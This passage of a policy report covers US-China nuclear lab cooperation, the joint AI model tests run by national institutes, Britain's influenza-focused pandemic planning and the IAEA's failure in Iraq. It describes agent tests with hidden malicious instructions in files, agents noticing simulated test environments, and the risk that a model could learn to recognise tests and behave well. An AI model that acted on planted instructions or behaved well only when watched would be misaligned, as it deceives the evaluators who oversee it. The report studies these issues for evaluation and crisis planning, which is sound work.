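A rival that is refused help may get it from another country. Chinese weapons scientists began working with Russian ones in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020. According to Hecker, that work focused on science relevant to weapons and much less on security and safety. Los Alamos suspected in 1994 that China might already have received help from Russia with coded locks.

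### Safer weapons and calmer crises

There is fairly good evidence that cooperation made accidents and theft less likely. Russian sites received guards, containers and reliable records of nuclear material, all of which reduce known dangers. Through the civilian contacts that survived, China and the United States also improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Roth thinks the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be much higher without the Russian programme, which is plausible, but serious nuclear accidents and thefts are so rare that nobody can count how many the work prevented. The effect on China's weapons sites is also uncertain, because the Americans could no longer visit them after 1999.

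There is much less evidence that cooperation changed how governments behaved in a crisis. The Norwegian rocket scare of January 1995 came a month after Russia and the United States signed the warhead safety agreement, and the laboratories' new friendships seem to have played no part in calming Russian commanders. This isn't surprising, since the trust was between designers and engineers, while presidents and generals decided whether to retaliate. Yang's "no mixing" rule made the Chinese contacts possible, but it also kept those contacts away from the people who would handle an emergency.

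The best evidence for the trust claim is the response to the Soviet collapse. Scientists who had met in 1988 to measure explosions were able, four years later, to start work on a danger that none of them had planned for. Their earlier contacts let the two governments act together sooner. But the emergency lasted for years and both governments wanted the same outcome, so the case doesn't show that such contacts can restrain governments that are threatening each other.

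Exchanges about North Korea are a smaller example. Between 2004 and 2010 Hecker visited the country seven times and compared notes with Hu and his colleagues in Beijing after each trip. He believes this helped both governments understand the North Korean nuclear programme better, but concedes that his assessments had little effect on American policy.

### Which came first, trust or good relations?

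Much of the cooperation followed improvements in political relations. The 1988 experiment took place under Gorbachev, the Russian programme grew after the Cold War, and Hecker tried to revive the Chinese one in late 2003 because relations between Washington and Beijing had become unusually good. Comparing years with and without cooperation would therefore overstate how much the laboratories' work reduced tensions.

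However, some exchanges took place when relations were bad. McNaughton gave his speech about coded locks at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, which fits Ding's view that sharing simple ideas requires little trust. The workshop on dismantling warheads took place in June 2000, a year after NATO's war against Yugoslavia, which Russia had bitterly opposed. An American nuclear regulator visited China in spring 2001, the same season as the aircraft collision near Hainan. Established work on a narrow subject can apparently continue through a year of bad relations, but the Russian programme did not last beyond 2014.

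Unofficial contacts last longer than official ones, perhaps because they commit governments to less. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that American and Chinese experts met in July at the nuclear security centre their governments opened together outside Beijing ten years ago. Rivalry has derailed official engagement between the two governments. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts, an American nuclear policy specialist, of similar unofficial talks on nuclear weapons. Roberts found that the talks helped each side understand the other's doctrines and fears but did not greatly reduce mistrust.

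RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the history of coded locks to argue that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. It suggests that the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China than to offer technical help with safety, which could also make Chinese AI more capable. Keeping to those topics would limit leaks, but it would probably also build less trust. The Russian and American scientists came to trust each other by solving difficult technical problems together, and the restrictions on the Chinese programme left much less room for that.

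## Joint testing of AI models by national institutes

A group of mostly allied governments already does technical AI safety work together. Their testing institutes have met in an international network since November 2024, and they published three joint tests in its first year. China does not belong to the network, so the tests are better evidence about cooperation between allies than between rivals.

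### From safety to measurement

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The institutes test advanced AI models and research testing methods. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), testing gave decision-makers a shared language, which helped them reach cooperation agreements. An international network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

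In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At a meeting in San Diego that December, the network's members confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (CADE, *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). Dropping the word "safety" may have made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, promises that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

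Britain is coordinating the network in 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agree, including that testers should state their aims beforehand and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. In July, members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network still had all ten members at that point.

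National institutes have published few joint tests of AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) looked for every joint exercise the institutes' network had published by October 2026 and found three. The latest was from July 2025, and the United States did not take part in it. Smaller groups may be filling the gap, since Singapore AISI describes a separate evaluation with its Korean counterpart that tested whether AI agents leak data.

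### China's testing bodies

China has no single government institute that matches the British or American one. In February 2025 several Chinese organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition whose members do most of the technical work.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists several Chinese AI safety efforts. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains a set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench. In July 2026 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a second version of their framework for managing the risks of advanced models. An industry alliance has also brought Chinese companies together to sign safety commitments.

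This resembles what the network's members do, but no Chinese body is among the named participants in the joint tests. When the network tested models in Mandarin in early 2025, Australia ran the independent tests. It is unclear whether members ever invited a Chinese institute.

Some Chinese experts would like more contact with the United States. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes "joint discussions" between the two countries on evaluation and safety testing. Discussions would be a more modest step than joint tests, and probably easier to agree on.

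### Three exercises

| Published | Leads | Models | Tests | Others taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Other members gave advice, but the report does not name them |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, plus hacking tests | The other seven members, some in very small roles |
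| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Two models as agents, two as judges and two in the hacking tests, all unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 hacking tasks | All remaining members except the United States |

The first exercise was a trial run. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the more useful lesson from the early exercises was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes" (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*).

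The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so Singapore had another AI model score them and asked human reviewers to check the scores. Adan and colleagues report that the model's scores differed from the reviewers' more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu.

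For the third exercise, testers used two judge models and kept the models' verdicts on a separate sheet so that the verdicts would not influence the human reviewers. The testers also moved from chatbots to agents, which plan and use tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could handle unsafely, for example by posting a password along with some tweets.

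One agent passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14 and 35 per cent. These pass rates understate the agents' safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in one of these ways. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46 per cent has a sampling margin of about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

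The automated judges did worse than before. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent, with the highest rates mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When a task asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classified the request as innocent. In most languages they were more lenient than the humans, so an official relying on their scores would usually have overestimated the agents' safety.

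Several institutes changed the test set-up to see how it affected the results. French testers noticed that the judges had to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew. They wrote shorter instructions without that step and added a question about whether the tools had failed. Korean testers found that changing the randomness of a model's answers had no significant effect on its safety score. Larger models mostly scored better than smaller ones, with one exception that nobody could fully explain.

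### Two testers and one hacking test

The hacking tests came closest to independent laboratories checking one another. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two downloadable models on the same two sets of puzzles, with the same starting settings. Each then varied some of those settings. The puzzle set affected the results far more than the instructions or tools did. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), barely helped.

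Repeated attempts mattered more. On the easier puzzle set, one model solved 49 per cent of the puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and for the other model the figure was 57 per cent. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task one time in five. An institute that tries once has an 80 per cent chance of seeing it fail. An institute that tries ten times has a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

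of seeing it succeed at least once. The two could report opposite findings to their governments, and both would be telling the truth. If they had agreed on the number of attempts beforehand, this confusion would not arise.

The testers also found faults in their own test setup. In 13 to 40 per cent of the puzzles that the models failed, the simulated computer had a bug, such as a missing file. The models could still have solved these puzzles another way, but the bugs may have made them look weaker than they were. There is also a mix-up in the published results. Seah and colleagues report that more random answers hurt the performance of "Model E", whereas UK AISI's online summary attributes this result to "Model F". The error is harmless in a study of methods, but it would matter if officials were deciding which of the two models to shut down.

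The models of 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the lessons about repeated attempts, faulty equipment and lenient judges still apply.

### What the exercises prepare for

If criminals stole an unreleased model and posted its weights online, several governments might want to know within two days how good it was at hacking. Staff in London, Canberra and Brussels could each download it and run tests that they have already run together. They would know which settings to agree on and which results to distrust. They would also know one another; the report on the third exercise names 70 contributors from nine members. Most of this preparation would also help in a different kind of crisis.

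Participants have had unequal roles in the joint tests. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the main tests in every exercise. No record shows Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose this arrangement, and reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Still, if Singapore were busy with its own emergency, Kenya might not be able to repeat the tests without help. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work.

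The joint testing exercises have not shown that the institutes can work quickly. They were research projects, with weeks of translation and discussion about what counted as a pass. A timed drill on an unfamiliar model would test emergency capacity better, but the network has not published one.

Access is a harder problem. Anyone can download an open model, but if the thieves kept the weights to themselves, the institutes would need the developer to give them access. Developers decide who may examine an unreleased model and how closely. An institute's arrangement with a company does not entitle its foreign partners to the same access. The joint exercises gave the institutes little practice at securely sharing a model that its owner wanted to protect.

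Most of the institutes also lack the authority to act on what they find. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, because it helps enforce the AI Act. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

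A testing network does not automatically pass on warnings. Australia had been a member from the start, yet its AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare breach days after another agency did.

### How many countries practise together

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference compared 24 countries' preparations for AI risks in November 2026. Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study. The researchers graded each country from S (the highest grade) to D on 22 indicators, using laws, official announcements and other public records up to 31 August. One indicator covers cross-border notification and joint exercises.

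| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A signed arrangement with another country for sharing information on AI risks, a safety notice or guidance issued jointly with a foreign institution, and participation in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario |
| A | The exercise and one of the other two |
| B | Any one of the three |
| C | Only membership of an international network of cyber emergency teams |
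| D | None of these |

Seven of the 24 countries earned an S or an A, which the researchers describe as "relatively stable arrangements". Fourteen reached that level for taking part in international bodies, standards work and shared evaluations, but only six for domestic systems that report incidents and near misses. Governments seem to find it easier to join an international body than to rehearse an emergency with its members, and many would have little information to share because their own reporting is weak.

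The criteria give a lot of weight to practice, so a country with a signed agreement and several joint warnings still gets only a B if it has never joined an exercise. Joint tests of models count under a different indicator, so a country could take part in all three of the network's tests without raising its grade on this one. The US-China channel for AI incidents came too late to be included in the study, but it alone would have given each country no more than a B.

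A grade of S may still mean little in a crisis, because one short cyber drill with an AI scenario counts as much as a demanding exercise with ministers, and the grades do not measure how fast anyone responded. The grades are based only on public evidence, so they omit secret arrangements, and they also exclude military uses of AI. The sample includes every country in the testing network except Kenya, and the paper warns against applying its results to countries outside it.

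The World Internet Conference recommends named cross-border contact points, agreed criteria for escalating incidents, response deadlines and joint exercises. It suggests learning from Polaris II, a multinational disease-outbreak exercise that the World Health Organization held in April 2026. It also suggests that governments first compare testing methods and only later consider accepting one another's results.

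### What a rival could learn

Testing with China would raise the question of how much the other side would learn about building powerful AI, which matters less among allies. Nuclear scientists found that principles were easier to share than designs. Some parts of AI testing are likewise easier to share than others, although the risk ratings below are a judgement and nobody has measured the risks.

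| Activity | What a rival could gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on terms and report formats | Very little | Very low |
| Sharing general test methods | Better ways to measure and improve its own models | Low |
| Sharing dangerous-capability results | Knowledge of what a model can do and how its safeguards fail | Low for a bare pass or fail, high for full transcripts |
| Sharing questions from dangerous-capability tests | A guide to harmful skills, or answers its models can memorise | High |
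| Letting a rival use an unreleased model | Answers on which to train its own model | High without strict limits |
| Handing over the weights | The model itself | Very high and irreversible |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall and colleagues, examines whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share safely, because a useful test often has to describe the danger in detail.

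The network's members face a similar problem among themselves. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold questions about hacking or weapons of mass destruction, as well as effective ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing this material could help criminals. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test, because a model trained on them may score well without having the skill being tested.

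Sceptics can argue that even general methods help a rival. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and the network's new guidance includes advice on doing so. A developer could use the same techniques to make a model more useful, including for hacking. Engineers can also use a good test to check whether their latest change worked. A government that knew exactly what its rival's tests looked like could train a model to recognise them and behave well. Some agents in the third exercise already seemed to notice that their surroundings were simulated. In the English tasks alone, the testers counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other.

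These drawbacks are real, but they are small for most general methods because those are already public. The third exercise drew nearly all its agent tasks from published collections, and both sets of hacking puzzles were public too. For one of those sets, the testers used software from CAISI, although the United States took no part. A Chinese laboratory could use the same tasks and software without joining the tests. The sceptics' argument is stronger for unpublished techniques that draw out much more of a model's capability, and governments have good reason to withhold those.

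Access to models is riskier because their answers can be used to train other models, a technique called distillation. American officials allege that Chinese companies trained their models partly on the answers of American ones. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that the government was finding evidence of this (Asia Times, 2026). Distillation usually takes far more answers than a joint test, so limiting the number of questions would reduce the danger. Even so, companies are cautious about letting competitors probe their models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude it.

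American and Chinese institutes could begin with a model that anyone can download. Each would run the same public test at home, then they would exchange settings and scores and try to explain any differences. Britain, Australia and the EU have already worked this way. Neither side would need access to the other's computers or secrets, and each would learn how the other measures danger. The exercise would reveal nothing about either side's unreleased models, so it would be only a first step towards the comparison of pre-release tests that Bessent has said he expects.

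## Preparing for the wrong threat: pandemic plans and nuclear inspections

Joint tests prepare institutes for the dangers the test designers had in mind, but a different danger may arrive first. An institution that has become rigid will keep preparing for the old danger. Britain's pandemic plans before 2020 and international nuclear inspections before 1991 were both designed for the wrong scenario. Britain dropped its plan when COVID-19 arrived, while the nuclear inspectors kept their organisation and gained new powers.

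### Why Britain planned for influenza

British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of COVID-19. They had good reason to, because influenza had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century. From that record they estimated a 3 per cent chance of another in any year, and they thought a bad one could kill 750,000 people in Britain. Experts in other Western countries agreed. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, accepts that influenza was and remains the biggest predictable pandemic threat, but concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

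The mistake began in the risk assessment. Officials described each type of risk with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and in 2019 they had two for infectious disease. In the first, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people. In the second, which was based on SARS, a new disease other than influenza would make 2,000 people ill and kill 200. Officials used these low figures even though their scientific advisers had called such an outbreak likely but warned that they could not estimate its probability or impact more precisely.

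Such a number matters a great deal when governments rank risks by expected harm. An influenza pandemic with a 3 per cent annual chance of killing 750,000 people would cause an average of 22,500 deaths a year. If the new disease had a 20 per cent annual chance of appearing and killed 200 people, its average would be 40. A coronavirus pandemic with a 1 per cent annual chance and 500,000 deaths would have averaged 5,000, far above the SARS scenario, but nobody could rank it because it was not on the list. SARS and MERS, a related disease first identified in 2012, had given some warning. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on disease surveillance, told the inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

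The risk assessments also reassured readers that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for the plan, the government did not produce one, and Hallett is not satisfied that one ever existed.

### What the 2011 strategy assumed

Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Its authors assumed that half the population would develop symptoms and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people would die. For the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020, that comes to

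67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

They also assumed that nobody could keep a new virus out of the country or stop it from spreading. The government would give advice on hygiene and when to stay at home, and encourage healthy people to carry on as normally as possible. It would use legal compulsion only as a last resort. Planners had to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths within 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks.

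Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" of coping with deaths was a bigger error than choosing the wrong virus. He has an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, although he had been responsible for it for 18 months. But his argument is strong, because a government that followed the strategy in a severe influenza pandemic would also have done little to stop the spread.

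British health officials knew how to trace and isolate the contacts of infected people. The National Health Service had a programme that did this on a small scale for rare, dangerous infections. Nobody connected it with the pandemic strategy, so nobody prepared to test and trace a whole country. COVID-19 spread too widely for the programme to handle, and the pandemic strategy contained no serious attempt to stop the spread.

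On paper, planners could adapt the strategy to a disease like SARS, and officials had a saying, "ready for flu, ready for anything". But adapting it required laboratories that could process many more tests, people who could trace contacts, and a way to support those who had to stay at home. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic. In March 2020 the government improvised a lockdown without guidelines.

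### Warnings from exercises, and what still helped

In February 2016, officials practised responding to MERS, a coronavirus disease, in England in Exercise Alice. Participants asked for quarantine options and better tools for tracking contacts. That October, officials practised for a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the organisers concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with one. Cygnus began in the seventh week of the imagined pandemic, when the virus had spread widely, so participants could not practise stopping it early.

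Neither exercise led to a new strategy. By 2020 officials had completed only some of the work recommended after Cygnus, partly because the government had reassigned staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In November 2018 officials agreed that the 2011 strategy needed a "refresh", meaning minor changes. A year later they gave themselves another six months to make them.

Some of the preparation was useful despite the wrong forecast because it could serve against more than one virus. Lawyers turned a draft influenza bill into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Hospitals drew on a stockpile of protective equipment bought for influenza, though it contained no gowns. The government had paid about £3.8 million over a decade for nine "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and start when a disease appears. Oxford scientists who had worked on a MERS vaccine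 used the same technology against COVID-19.

### Countries that had met SARS or MERS

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where 186 people caught it and 38 died. The government then changed the law to allow quick approval of new tests in an emergency and to let contact tracers use phone and bank-card records. It approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020 and was soon testing more than 10,000 people a day. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. By the end of 2020 South Korea had recorded about 900 COVID-19 deaths and Taiwan seven. The United Kingdom, with about 30 per cent more people than South Korea, had recorded more than 70,000.

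South Korea was partly lucky that the pandemic virus was a coronavirus, the kind it had prepared for. Contact tracing works less well against influenza, which passes between people more quickly. Experience with SARS also did not guarantee success. The disease killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, yet Canada recorded about 15,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

Britain and New Zealand had both prepared for influenza, but New Zealand's plan included stages for keeping a virus out and stamping it out. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and recorded 25 Covid deaths that year. A remote island country can keep a virus out more easily than Britain can, and New Zealand's ministers went further than their plan. Even so, the comparison supports Hancock's point, because only New Zealand's planners had taken stopping the virus seriously.

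### How Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors

From the 1970s, most countries without nuclear weapons signed agreements with the IAEA that required them to declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors checked the declarations, but on routine visits they could go only to agreed points in each plant, because countries with large nuclear industries had wanted to limit the intrusion. Under these rules, inspectors could detect a government diverting declared material to make a bomb, but they were unlikely to uncover a separate, secret programme. The IAEA later acknowledged that it had focused mainly on what states declared.

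Iraq declared part of its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors went there twice a year. Thorne, who led one of the later missions, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the inspectors had no firm information.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered much more intrusive inspections. The first team went looking for a programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the team noticed that the plant had needed far more electricity than making transformers would explain. Experts who had worked on the American atomic bomb in the 1940s studied photographs of the buildings and helped identify an electromagnetic enrichment method that the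 United States had long ago abandoned. The inspectors had therefore started with the wrong idea of the technology and an incomplete list of sites.

Iraq kept moving the evidence. When guards refused to let the second team into a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by another exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly 100 heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

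The Washington Institute counts thirty sites with nuclear activities in post-war Iraq, only one of which Iraq had declared as containing nuclear material. Even the new inspections did not find everything. According to FAS, Iraq released considerably more information only after a senior general, Hussein Kamel, left the country in August 1995.

### Repairing the inspections

In February 1992, the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors already had the authority to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct (IAEA, 2013). In 1993 it asked the staff for further proposals. The staff separated the measures that existing agreements allowed from those that required new legal authority, and the first group went ahead from 1995. A committee of governments negotiated the rest, which the board approved as the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997.

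The table lists the main new powers, with a judgement of how much each would have helped in Iraq.

| New power or information | Would it have helped before 1991? |
|---|---|
| Short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site | Probably, in the undeclared parts of Tuwaitha |
| Information on all nuclear work, from uranium mines to waste | Perhaps, if inspectors could compare Iraq's account with other sources |
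| Environmental samples from undeclared locations | Yes, but only if somebody had suspected the right place |
| Information on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment | Perhaps, if the countries selling to Iraq had reported it |

Several things made the repair possible. Iraq's programme was an undeniable embarrassment, and signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea soon followed. The Cold War was over, and the IAEA had experienced staff. Thorne notes that its inspectors in Iraq had worked together before, whereas the UN teams for missiles and chemical weapons had not and took longer to organise.

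The wording of the old agreements also helped, because it covered all of a country's nuclear material and allowed special inspections beyond the agreed points. The board could therefore widen the inspectors' task within nine months of their first post-war visit to Iraq, while the measures that needed new legal authority took six years. If the agreements had named only certain plants, widening the task would also have required a new negotiation.

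Some lawyers think the board stretched the old wording too far. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls the IAEA's interpretation revisionist and traces it to the aftermath of the Gulf War. Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* defends the interpretation, but reports that some member states had begun to challenge it. They did so while debating a separate reform, the IAEA's (2014) proposal to consider a country's nuclear activities as a whole when planning inspections. A broad mandate makes it faster to fix an inspection system, but governments may later dispute how broad the mandate is.

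The Additional Protocol also binds only countries that accept it. More than 140 have done so, but the refusals may matter most. UN resolutions between 2006 and 2010 required Iran to ratify the protocol, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) finds that Iran did not comply with most of the resolutions' provisions. Inspectors learned how much they had missed in Iraq only because it lost a war and had to let them in. An AI inspectorate with the same blind spot might never get a similar chance to discover it.

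### How preparation narrows

Planning for a single reference scenario takes less work than planning for several, which helps explain why officials keep using one. Katharine Hammond, who ran the British unit responsible for civil emergencies, told the inquiry that her unit lacked the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. Governments then assign money, staff and committees to the chosen scenario. In 2008 a committee on pandemic influenza replaced two advisory groups, one of which had covered all new infections. A group with a wider remit, covering new respiratory viruses, took over in 2014, but the strategy stayed the same. In 2017 the government created a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Because such a board's agenda and budget already concern influenza, other preparations can lose out even if no member opposes them.

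Likelihood rankings reinforce the choice. In 2019 British officials left out any risk that they thought had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening within about two years. Nobody can say whether an unprecedented threat meets that threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that the British register treats AI as a long-term pressure that makes other risks worse, not as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. Exercises can then make the plan look sounder than it is. If every rehearsal begins with the expected threat, participants get better at carrying out the plan without finding out whether they need a different one.

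Planning for more scenarios does not help if they resemble one another. In the mid-2000s the US government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. A skill that helped only against terrorists could therefore count 12 times as much as one that helped only after a hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues write that the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

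### Planning around capabilities

Capability-based planning is meant to avoid this. Planners collect a wide range of scenarios, list what a government might need to do in them, and look for capabilities that help in many. The appeal is clearest when there are many unlikely threats. If ten independent threats each have a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a year, the chance that at least one occurs is

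1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent,

three times the British estimate for influenza. A government that prepared only for the likeliest threat would miss most of that risk.

Mengesha and colleagues piloted the method on AI crises in August 2026. To avoid a lopsided list like the American one, they chose three either-or questions for each of four classes of crisis and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. If several scenarios fitted, they used the most severe.

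| Class of crisis | Questions used to vary the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI capability concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible? Have AI systems begun to improve themselves? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that actor authorised to use AI this way? Does a human approve the decisive action? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Is the capability concentrated? |
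| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the capability concentrated? Does a human approve the decisive action? |

Each capability was defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, the raters asked whether it created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise the capability in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They scored the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3, writing down their reasons before the scores.

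Governments want different things, so the pilot compared five decision rules. Each rule ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they pass a test.

| Rule | Test in each scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The capability is at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
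| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

International joint action ranked near the top under most of these rules, including the no-regret rule, probably because many AI crises cross borders and working with other governments usually helps a little and seldom does severe damage. It therefore does well under rules that count partial help. Suppose joint action helps partly in 21 of 28 scenarios, while cutting off a dangerous model is decisive in 9 and useless in the rest. Joint action ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps in 75 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for cutting off the model. If decisive help is worth five times as much as partial help, cutting off the model ranks first, by 45 points to 21.

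The rule is also weaker than the name "no-regret" suggests. A capability passes in a scenario even if its side effects are significant, as long as they are not severe. If it does severe harm in another scenario, it earns no point there but does not lose any. A crisis channel that helped in twenty scenarios and started a war in one would still rank high. A government using the method should therefore also list each capability's worst result.

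In the pilot, the gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, and concentration of power, at 57 per cent. It was 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do some of the work. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28 per cent. Buying just the most widely useful capabilities might therefore achieve little in the scenarios that worry people most.

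All these results are weak evidence. The team did the rating itself instead of asking a wide panel of experts. It rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, so joint action could rank above the other 12 and still be no better than any of the 52 unrated ones. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative and that a different team would have chosen different scenarios.

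Their choice of scenarios could also repeat the American mistake in a milder form. They preferred crises with clear triggers or tangible harm, which makes slow losses of control easier to miss. None of the four classes is devoted to conflict between states that rely on AI. They weighted every scenario equally, so these choices directly affect the ranking. But the questions are public, so critics can see what is missing and add it.

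### Rules for bodies built early

A plan should expire unless someone renews it. Patrick Vallance, a former British chief scientific adviser, suggested expiry dates to the inquiry, and Hallett recommends a full reassessment at least every three years. An expiry date would have forced British officials to defend the 2011 strategy instead of postponing its update. Three years is probably too long for something that changes as fast as AI. Governments could review AI plans every year and after events agreed in advance, such as the first confirmed theft of a leading model's weights.

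Exercises should include crises the body was not designed for, and some should start early enough in the scenario for participants to prevent the worst outcomes. A US-China channel built for sudden incidents might rehearse a stolen model one year and a slow build-up of small failures the next. Hallett wants governments to publish the findings of each exercise within three months and a plan of action within six, which would make the findings of another exercise like Alice harder to ignore. She also recommends outside "red teams" to challenge official assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's assessment of 23 national response capabilities included a red team for the first time in 2026.

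Founders should define a body's task by its purpose rather than by a list of current threats. The IAEA's board was able to extend its inspections because the old agreements covered all of a country's nuclear material. But a broad mandate needs capacity behind it, as the unused flexibility in the British strategy shows. Rivals also agree more easily to narrow duties, so an AI agreement could combine narrow duties with broad permissions. Governments would have to report only a few kinds of incident, but duty officers could use the link for any urgent message, as American officials used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center on 11 September 2001.

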